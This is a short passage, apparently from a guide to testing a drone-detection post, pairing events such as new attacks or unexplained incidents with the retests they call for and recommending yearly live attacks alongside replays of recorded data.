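| New attack in a war or in published research | That attack, alone and with the likeliest others |
| New season or new construction nearby | Ordinary flights, to count wrongly rejected drones |
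| Unexplained incident, or a lasting change in the alarm rate | A replay of the saved data before anyone changes the system |

The planned release of GPUThor's attack code in November 2026 would be such an event for a post that uses one of the vulnerable graphics cards. But a replayed recording cannot respond when the radar varies its pulses, and it contains only the attacks that earlier testers thought of. A new team should therefore also carry out live attacks on the post regularly, perhaps once a year, even if nothing there has changed.
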